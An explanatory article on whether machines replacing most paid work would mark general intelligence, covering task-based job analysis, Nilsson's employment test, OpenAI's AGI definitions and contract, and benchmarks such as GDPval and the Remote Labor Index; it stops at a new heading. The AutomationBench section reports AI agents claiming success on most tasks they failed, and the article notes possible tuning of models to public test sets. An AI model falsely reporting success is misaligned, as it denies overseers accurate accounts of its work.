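# Replacing most human workers as a test of general intelligence, and which jobs machines take first

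## What it means for a machine to replace a worker

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Definitions differ on how much breadth is enough, and researchers have not agreed on how to tell when a machine has AGI. Some proposed tests are based on the work people do for a living. People are paid to diagnose illnesses, lay bricks, calm angry customers and do many other things, so a machine that could do most of this work would seem to have a wide range of abilities. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a test of this kind in 2005, and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, bases its definition of AGI on a similar idea.

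Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether machines that could do most paid work would thereby show general intelligence, and about which work they would take first. They disagree partly because "replace" has several meanings. It can mean that a machine is able to do something a worker does, that it can do it for less money, that an employer installs it, or that somebody loses a job, and none of these guarantees the next.

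### A job is a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation generally split a job into tasks, such as drafting a letter or lifting a patient, because a machine usually takes over some tasks and leaves the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a job as a set of tasks and notes that pay typically depends on how well a person does all of them. If a machine takes over one task in a job of 20, the employer still needs somebody for the other 19, but a job with only one task disappears once a machine takes over that task.

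Researchers usually take task lists for US jobs from O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the Department of Labor. It holds detailed data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 statements of what people in them do. Its scores for the skills each occupation requires come mostly from surveys of workers. The sociologist Michael Handel found its scope and sampling impressive but also noted gaps, duplication and vaguely worded questions. Much research on AI and jobs still depends on it because few other sources describe so much work in one format.

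For example, O*NET lists 20 tasks for pharmacists, 14 core and six supplemental. Virginia Career VIEW's *Pharmacists*, from a state careers site, reproduces the list. The table below shortens the tasks and groups them by the demand that seems to dominate each one. The grouping is a judgement, not O*NET's, and several tasks could go in another row.

| Main demand | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 6 | Review prescriptions; analyse prescribing trends; keep records; plan procedures for mixing, packaging and labelling; publish educational material; update and troubleshoot databases |
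| Social | 9 | Advise on side effects and dosage; help patients manage conditions such as diabetes; help customers choose products; review drug treatment with other health professionals; refer patients elsewhere; teach student interns; settle billing problems with insurers; manage and hire staff; run health-promotion activities |
| Physical | 4 | Compound and dispense medicines; prepare sterile solutions; order, store and handle stock; assess the identity, strength or purity of medicines |
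| All three | 1 | Work in a hospital or clinic, dispensing, consulting or specialising |

Putting pills into bottles, the work many customers see behind the counter, is part of one or two of the 20 entries. Most of the others require more than one kind of ability. Compounding a medicine involves calculating, then weighing and mixing. Advising someone about drug interactions requires knowing pharmacology and noticing when the person has not understood. Showing a patient how to use a blood-pressure device involves handling it, explaining it and having some patience.

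O*NET's importance scores also show that a job can combine several kinds of work. For pharmacists, Virginia Career VIEW lists scores, out of 100, of 84.5 for documenting and recording information, 69.25 for assisting and caring for others, and 53.25 for controlling machines and processes. Other jobs combine the three in different proportions. A plumber has to diagnose a fault and explain the bill as well as fit the pipe. A machine with only one of these kinds of ability can therefore do part of many jobs but few of them from start to finish.

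The tasks that make up a job also change. O*NET's August 2026 release included newly emerging tasks for 49 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?*. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that firms redraw jobs after a machine takes over part of them, sometimes merging the remaining tasks into a broader role and sometimes dividing them among specialists. Crossing automated tasks off a fixed list can miss these changes.

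### Automation, augmentation and exposure

A machine automates a task when it does the task in a person's place, and augments the person when it makes them more productive at it. The same use of a machine can count as automation or augmentation depending on whether one looks at the task or at the job.

The American pharmacy chain Walgreens runs robotic centres that fill prescriptions for its stores, mostly for medicines that patients take regularly. Technicians load canisters with medicines, robots fill the prescriptions and pharmacists verify the result, according to BenefitsPRO's *Walgreens increasingly relies on robots for prescription fulfillment* (2025). The robots have automated the filling of bottles and created a new task, loading the canisters. A Walgreens executive told Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, that the system helps pharmacists spend more time on patient care. If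 the company's account is right, automating one task has augmented the pharmacist's job. Gans makes the general point that when a machine frees a worker's time and the worker spends it on the remaining tasks, the result can look like augmentation at the level of the occupation.

Firms can also automate part of a single task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate a system to pay for. Good accuracy may be fairly cheap, but the last stretch towards near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. Firms in the model therefore often use the machine for what it can do cheaply and keep people for the rest. Li and colleagues expect this arrangement to last for many tasks, rather than being only a stage on the way to full automation.

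Whether a machine replaces a worker also depends on how easily a task can be separated from the rest of the job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) point out that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on the cost of separating the tasks bundled into a job. In a weak bundle, AI takes over a task and the job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, the tasks are too interdependent to separate, so AI improves the work without removing the worker. Filling routine prescriptions looks like a task from a weak bundle, since Walgreens was able to move it to a different building. Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle, because reading images is hard to separate from talking to patients, consulting with surgeons and deciding hard cases. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists, yet Princeton's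 Bendheim Center for Finance describes the specialty as among the best paid and as hiring at record levels.

The term "exposure" causes the most confusion. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) applies it to tasks that people could do much faster, at comparable quality, with help from an AI system. Researchers often set the threshold at a saving of half the time. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which an occupation is exposed if it relies on abilities that AI is advancing. Under either definition, work can be exposed even if nobody loses a job or uses the technology. Exposure also depends on which technology is being considered. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) notes that one measure rates gas plant operators and railway conductors as highly exposed, although measures built around language models overlook them.

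Readers still routinely mistake exposure for a forecast. Imas describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ranked occupations by exposure in a weekend project, using a language model to estimate how digital each job was. The project's website warned that this was not a forecast of which jobs would shrink, but the ranking still went viral as evidence of coming job losses. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) makes a better comparison, between an exposure index and a map of earthquake zones, which shows the places at risk but not when an earthquake will happen.

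### From "can do it" to "lost the job"

Exposure is at most a rough guide to whether a machine can do a task, which is the first of the four events. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, treating exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, at any of which the process can stop.

**A machine can do the task, but not more cheaply.** Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, imagine a small bakery where a camera with trained software could take over the bakers' job of checking ingredients for spoilage. O*NET data imply that checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, the bakery could save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop, install and maintain the system. Even that saving assumes that the bakery can cut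 its wage bill to match the freed time, which adds up to less than a third of one baker's work.

Svanberg and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation as in the bakery example to American businesses outside farming. They found that, at the costs of the time, it would be worth automating tasks that account for only 23% of the wages firms pay for visual tasks. Technical limits explain little of this, since firms could feasibly automate 80% of computer vision tasks, according to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. The 2026 model by Li and colleagues, which allows for partial automation, puts the worthwhile share at about 11% for firms acting alone. Because the models differ, the lower figure does not mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024. Li and colleagues also find that the share rises sharply when one supplier can spread the cost of a system over the whole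 economy, so the calculation would be different for a bakery that could rent such a service.

**The machine is cheaper, but firms hold back.** Walgreens introduced its robotic centres in 2021 and paused their expansion in 2023 to deal with performance problems and collect feedback from stores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Walgreens expands use of robots to fill prescriptions, cut costs*. The chief executive at the time of the pause later told investors that the "last mile", the final stage of getting medicines to customers, had not worked as intended. The robots could still fill bottles throughout this period. Expansion resumed in 2025, when BenefitsPRO reported savings of about $500 million from lower excess stock and greater efficiency. By the summer of 2026 the chain had 14 centres. The savings figure dates from after the pause, so it cannot prove that the robots were already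 cheaper in 2023. But the complaint was about service, and a low cost per bottle would not have fixed that.

**Jobs can remain after firms adopt machines.** Walgreens' robotic centres fill an average of 40% of prescriptions at the stores they support, while pharmacists still fill orders for controlled substances by hand, according to Chain Store Age's *Walgreens reportedly expanding robotic prescription micro-fulfillment*. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pharmacy Technicians* projects that the number of technicians, who help pharmacists dispense medicines, will grow by 6% from 471,200 in the decade after 2025. This is limited evidence that the robots don't replace technicians, because a national projection doesn't isolate the effect of one chain's robots or show how many technicians pharmacies would have hired without them.

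An occupation that uses new machines can also lose jobs mainly for other reasons, so falling employment alone does not show that the machines caused the fall. Drug Channels (2026), which follows the economics of the pharmacy business, found that retail pharmacies employed 8,200 fewer pharmacists in 2025 than the year before, while hospitals employed 3,000 more. To explain the retail decline, it points to thin margins and to the nearly 3,000 stores that the two remaining national drugstore chains have closed since 2018.

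### What "most work" could mean

The result of a test based on machines doing "most" work can vary greatly depending on whether it counts occupations, tasks or pay. For example, Li and colleagues identify 420 tasks that a computer vision system might do, spread over 263 occupations. The O*NET data they use has 18,796 tasks and 1,016 occupations, so vision systems might do only about 2% of all tasks, but at least one task in about a quarter of occupations. According to a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024), vision tasks account for less than 2% of American non-farm compensation, and those worth automating account for only 0.4%.

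Counting occupations also means that pharmacy technicians, with 471,200 jobs, count the same as an occupation with a few thousand. Counting tasks avoids this problem but raises the question of how big a task is. On the pharmacists' list, contacting an insurer about a bill is one task, and so is working in a hospital or clinic, which could be somebody's entire career. Svanberg and colleagues found O*NET's tasks too broad for their purposes and divided them further. According to Dorsey and Oppler, two researchers at an American personnel-research organisation, detailed descriptions stay closer to the actual job, but a judgement about one of them is harder to apply to other occupations.

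A machine's score can also depend on whether partial success counts. Suppose one machine could do half of the tasks in every occupation, and another could do every task in half of the occupations and nothing in the rest. If all occupations had the same number of tasks, both machines would score 50% on a count of tasks. On a count of whole occupations, the first would score zero and the second would still score 50%.

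## The employment test and the definitions built on it

Nilsson published his "employment test" in 2005 in the *AI Magazine* article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted it to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge mistakes its typed conversation for a person's. In Nilsson's test, AI programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines do acceptably.

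Nilsson illustrated his test with 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a US job-listing website. The list, which is reproduced by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, includes paralegals, geographers and computer programmers, but also roofers' helpers, dishwashers and marriage counsellors. About a third of the jobs are mainly physical, so software alone could not do them. The training required ranges from almost none to several years. The work of maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are also on the list, includes everything in the "Wozniak test", another proposed test of AGI, in which a machine has to make coffee in a randomly chosen home. The full Job Bank list had more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson's lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008).

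Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people do all of them. But his test measures progress on a scale, and he did not settle how many jobs would be enough to pass. In the article's abstract, quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he claimed only that human-level AI would make it possible to automate *most* of the tasks people do for pay.

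The employment test doesn't include cost either. In a later essay, *The Future of Work*, Nilsson predicted that businesses would not hesitate to replace workers with cheaper machines, but this was a forecast of what would follow from human-level AI, not a condition for having it.

### One system that can learn a job

The fraction of jobs that machines can do could rise without any machine becoming more general. Engineers might build one machine to wash dishes, another to proofread and so on through all 1,500 jobs, and the score would reach 100%. Nilsson argued against pursuing the goal this way. He wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and that people could then teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. In the 2008 slides he connected this idea with Alan Turing's proposal for a "child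 programme". He listed it as one of six approaches to human-level AI and wrote that researchers would have to wait and see which worked.

The wording of the test doesn't include this condition, so a score can mislead. A company that trained a separate model for each occupation would raise the fraction of jobs done by machines without getting any closer to the system Nilsson wanted.

Others had already described machine intelligence in terms of work. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces his definition. It covers systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity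 and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Unlike Nilsson's test, which concerns only a machine's usefulness, Gubrud's definition also sets a condition on its internal workings.

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap for their field. Adams and colleagues, who published it in 2012, thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI. They adopted Nilsson's goal as the best practical one they could agree on. They also kept his idea of an educable system by requiring that a system take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did not meet this requirement. Moving it to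 insurance or call-centre work would have taken a lot of reprogramming, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person for each new sort of task. They based their milestones on the stages of human mental development, from infancy to adulthood, rather than on a growing list of jobs.

### How later versions differ

In the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's test but changes nearly every term. Machines have to outperform people, which is much harder than doing the work acceptably, and the definition leaves open whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. "Highly autonomous" excludes a system that works well only when somebody checks every step. "Most" supplies the pass mark that Nilsson left out. "Economically valuable" work might include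 unpaid childcare, which a list of paid jobs omits. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The definition has no condition about cost. The plural "systems" means a collection of specialised machines could qualify.

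In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes a system's level of ability from its breadth. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (AI systems trained on text) were general but barely articulate. OpenAI's charter sets a high bar for both level and breadth, while Nilsson's test is mainly about breadth.

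Researchers who survey AI experts often ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, but they have defined it differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey from 2012 and 2013, meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues, in surveys since 2016, have used a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell the experts to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. The small bakery's camera system would count towards Nilsson's fraction but would not meet Grace's standard, because it would cost more than it saved. Experts gave dates decades later when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

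Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test that doesn't compare AI with people. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. People could still approve some steps, open a bank account and sign documents.

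Suleyman's test at least requires a system to combine many kinds of work, as a person running a business does. But it covers only one kind of business, and the result depends partly on the market. If a thousand copies of the same AI took the test at once, they would compete for the same customers, and most might fail. Suleyman presented it as a test of what an AI could get done, not of AGI or even of intelligence. He called systems that could pass "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he expected to come before AGI.

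Suleyman's test requires the AI itself to do only work that can be done through a screen, and many recent definitions have the same limit. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), AGI at first meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and later to most of the "economically valuable" ones among them. METR, for example, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that last months. The charter's definition doesn't exempt physical work, so on a plain reading it still covers roofing and dishwashing.

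| Version | Standard the machine has to meet | Work that counts | Cost | Must one system do it all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's test (2005) | Acceptable work | Jobs that people ordinarily do | No condition | Not in the test, but Nilsson's aim |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Better than "humans" | Most economically valuable work | No condition | No |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | At least as good as a typical human | Most professions | No condition | Yes |
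| Grace and colleagues' surveys | Better than human workers | Every task, except where being human is an advantage | Cheaper than workers | No |
| Suleyman's test (2023) | $1 million made in a few months | Running an online retail business | $100,000 to start | Yes, with some human approvals |
| METR's definition | Expert level | The vast majority of non-physical work | No condition | Not specified |

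### Most of what?

An imaginary economy with 100 workers shows how much depends on whether "most work" means most jobs or most pay. Fifty do manual work for $40,000 a year, 30 do clerical work for $50,000 and 20 do professional work for $150,000. Manual workers earn $2 million in total, clerical workers $1.5 million and professionals $3 million, for a wage bill of $6.5 million. Suppose a machine can do all of the clerical and professional work but none of the manual work.

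The machine can do 50 of the 100 jobs, which is not "most", but those jobs account for $4.5 million in wages, or 69% of the wage bill. It therefore passes only if the test counts wages rather than workers. A machine that did the manual and clerical work instead would cover 80% of jobs but only 54% of wages. Counting wages gives more credit for doing well-paid work, and in this economy it favors software companies over robot makers.

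The result can also depend on whether one system has to do everything. If the company built one system for clerical work and another for professional work, the first would cover 23% of wages and the second 46%, so only the two together would pass on wages.

The score also depends on when somebody calculates it. If the 50 displaced workers all find manual jobs, then all 100 people do work that the machine cannot do. The share of people's work that the machine can do drops from 50% of jobs, or 69% of wages, to zero, although the machine is as capable as before.

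Including what employers spend on the machine doesn't solve this problem. If the machine does each displaced worker's old job for $5,000 a year, employers spend $250,000 on it and $4 million on people, so it accounts for about 6% of spending on work. It does all the work that used to earn people 69% of all wages, but that work is now cheap, so it has little weight in a measure based on current prices.

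One solution is to count the jobs that existed on a fixed date, as Nilsson in effect did when he used the Job Bank's list. But the result then depends heavily on the date. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, so tractors and combine harvesters would score well on a list of jobs from that year, though nobody considers them AGI. A recent list avoids this problem, but researchers would have to keep updating it, and each update would remove some of the work that machines had already taken over.

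### When the definition was part of a contract

The definition of AGI once had legal consequences. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by disputing the claim. Willison points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the charter's definition.

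Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The Information, a technology news site, described the definition in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

Profits are easier to measure than a share of all work, but they are a poor substitute for it. A narrow product with enough customers could earn $100 billion, while a machine that could do every job on Nilsson's list might earn less if competitors sold similar machines and prices fell. The reported wording also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met the threshold before it had earned the money. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive,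 has suggested a different economic standard, 10% growth in the world economy. METR lists this among the definitions based on effects instead of capabilities.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a claim or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed.

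Two months later the two companies removed the link between AGI and their payments. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge, another technology news site, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's president later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

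### The announcements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate software much as a person does. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might later see it as the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it "up to the reader to decide", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

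When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that a system was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

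On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang had already declared the arrival of AGI in March, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, when he claimed that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. The company claim is about work, but it is closer to Suleyman's test than to Nilsson's because it concerns success in one business rather than a share of all jobs. In August Huang told investors that AGI made little sense as a milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks.

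Neither man specified a definition, test or threshold in his September statement, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers. Journalists supplied different definitions. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) used the charter's, while The Next Web used another of OpenAI's, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The choice matters because a system could be in some sense smarter than most people and still be unable to wash a dish.

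Brockman pointed to one result, Astra's very high score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goals without written instructions. The score might be evidence of the ability to learn that Nilsson wanted, but the benchmark does not measure how much paid work a system can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, Information Age reported. OpenAI also published Astra's scores on several tests of computer use and professional work. But according to Tech Trenches, a personal blog, the launch materials did not include a score on OpenAI's own test of economic work, which would have been more relevant to the charter's definition.

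## How current AI systems score on paid work

Taken literally, Nilsson's employment test would require putting a machine into every job on a long list and asking employers whether its work was acceptable. Researchers use a cheaper method, giving AI systems samples of paid work and judging the results, often against what a professional produced. The scores therefore cover tasks or projects rather than whole jobs, and they vary widely. In February 2026, the best models matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on one such test, but on only 4% of projects in another.

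### GDPval

The 74% comes from GDPval, the OpenAI test that was missing from Astra's launch. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it includes up to five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. A language model labelled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

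Up to 40% of the work in one of these occupations could therefore be non-computer work, which GDPval doesn't test. So even a perfect score would not show that a model could do all 44 jobs.

People who had worked in the occupations wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience, and had 14 on average. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished response. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises an example in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. The manager gets a price list and has to search the web for the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and an expert needs about seven hours for a typical one. At least three people reviewed every task.

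OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used those for its main results. For each task, another professional from the same occupation reviews the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes more than an hour. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine from clues such as the many em dashes in the work of OpenAI's models, or because xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name in its work. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the results depend a good deal on the graders' taste.

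A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred its work to the expert's. Researchers often add ties to this figure. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons and tied 14% by February 2026, for a combined 74%. If its work had been exactly as good as the experts', with the same share of ties, it would have won 43% and its combined figure would have been 57%, so it was well past parity on these tasks.

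GDPval's win rate does not show whether a model's work was good enough to use. A model can win because the expert's version was poor, or lose with work that an employer would have accepted. In this respect GDPval is closer to OpenAI's charter, which requires machines to outperform people, than to Nilsson's standard of acceptable work.

When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it did particularly well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work carefully, along with some changes to its tools, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

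Newer models score higher on the public tasks, though not on similar tasks that they are less likely to have seen. Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, lists five models from 2026 that score between 79% and 86% on the original public set and between 58% and 65% on Mercor's extended version. Mercor doesn't define its score, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 74%. The extended tasks may be harder, but the models also rank differently on them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes last of the five on the public tasks and first on the extended ones. That would be surprising if difficulty were the only difference, and it suggests that some developers have tuned their models to the public set, deliberately or not.

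The public tasks also become outdated. More than half of GDPval's tasks require web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written from the perspective of a time that has now passed. One task requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven, so a test meant to track the best models should concentrate on fields where those models matter most, such as chip design and biology. This is a reasonable way to measure the progress of the best models, but it would make a poor employment test because that must also include ordinary work.

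### The Remote Labor Index

The 4% comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025. Its tasks are real projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, for about $600 on average. The 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*.

The AI system gets the client's brief and the input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

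At launch, the best system passed 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives that model's score as 16.1%. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so 15.8% probably understates what the best systems can now do.

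The Center's examples show that work can look good and still fail. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen.

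A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges often don't. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its average was about right. But its automation rate for GPT-5.5 was 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so such a judge can help compare models but can't measure how much work they can do.

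### Why the two scores are so far apart

The two tests have similar grading standards, although "a client would accept it" sounds like a higher bar than "an expert preferred it". Both compare the AI's work with a professional's and give credit for a tie, so grading probably doesn't explain the gap. The table, which uses Brand and Burnham's figures, shows that the tests differ more in other ways. It also includes a third test, Mercor's APEX-Agents.

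| Test | Kind of work | Origin of the tasks | Average time for a person | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | Experts devised them | 7 hours | Experts | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Experts devised them and made them hard for models | 2 hours | An AI model, using a checklist | 30% |
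| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia | Past freelance projects | 29 hours | Experts | 4% |

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval's tasks usually require a document or a spreadsheet, whereas most RLI projects require visual or audio work, which AI models have been worse at than text. One RLI project, which took a freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

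The length of the projects, which Brand and Burnham also cite, explains less than it seems to. In its later results, the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall on projects that took humans longer, and if anything rose slightly. In the table, models also did much worse on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks than on GDPval's seven-hour ones. APEX-Agents gives the model files that include many irrelevant ones, while GDPval supplies only what the task needs.

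Limited time and tools also held models back on the RLI. In the original trials, models had one hour per project and little of the right software. The Center now allows up to 24 hours, supplies more than 30 professional applications, and adds a second AI agent that criticises the work until it improves or the money runs out. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from these changes rather than better models, and the early score understated what models could do. The rise is still real, because an employer could provide the same conditions.

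### Working inside a company's software

GDPval and the RLI score finished products, but much office work consists of small changes to a company's records. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built AutomationBench to test such work. In one task described in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an AI agent has to record a sale to a customer called Meridian Corp and notify the right team.

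The agent starts with a simulated company and one message. The customer database has three customers with nearly identical names. The deal is in euros, and the exchange-rate spreadsheet has an old rate and a new one. The rules on whom to notify are in an email that the message doesn't mention. Those rules require another notice if the customer has a serious complaint open, and the complaint is filed under the customer's parent company. The agent can't ask anyone for help.

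A program then checks six things, including that no email went to three teams that had no reason to hear about the sale. If any check fails, the agent scores zero for the task. GPT-6 Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. By early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models scored highest in five of the six business functions that Zapier tests, from 46% in customer support to 68% in marketing and operations. GPT-6.2 Astra led in the sixth, human resources, with 43%.

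Zapier found that when agents failed, they usually reported success. In one analysis, a Claude Opus model did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. An employer can work around an agent that reports that it is stuck, but a false report of success leaves someone else to find the mistake.

OpenAI also published Astra's scores on two broader tests. OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model carries out computer tasks by operating software as a person would. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The test gives partial credit, so Astra did not necessarily finish 72.6% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work in many fields, Astra scored 59.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%.

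Scores like these depend on how the developer runs the test. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1% on AutomationBench, but Wade Foster of Zapier put it at 28.8%, in a post reproduced by eChai Ventures. Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore 23 percentage points using OpenAI's figure, or 13 using Foster's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed several figures after publishing them, not always in Astra's favour. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any level of effort, which may be higher than a typical customer gets.

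### An employer tries it

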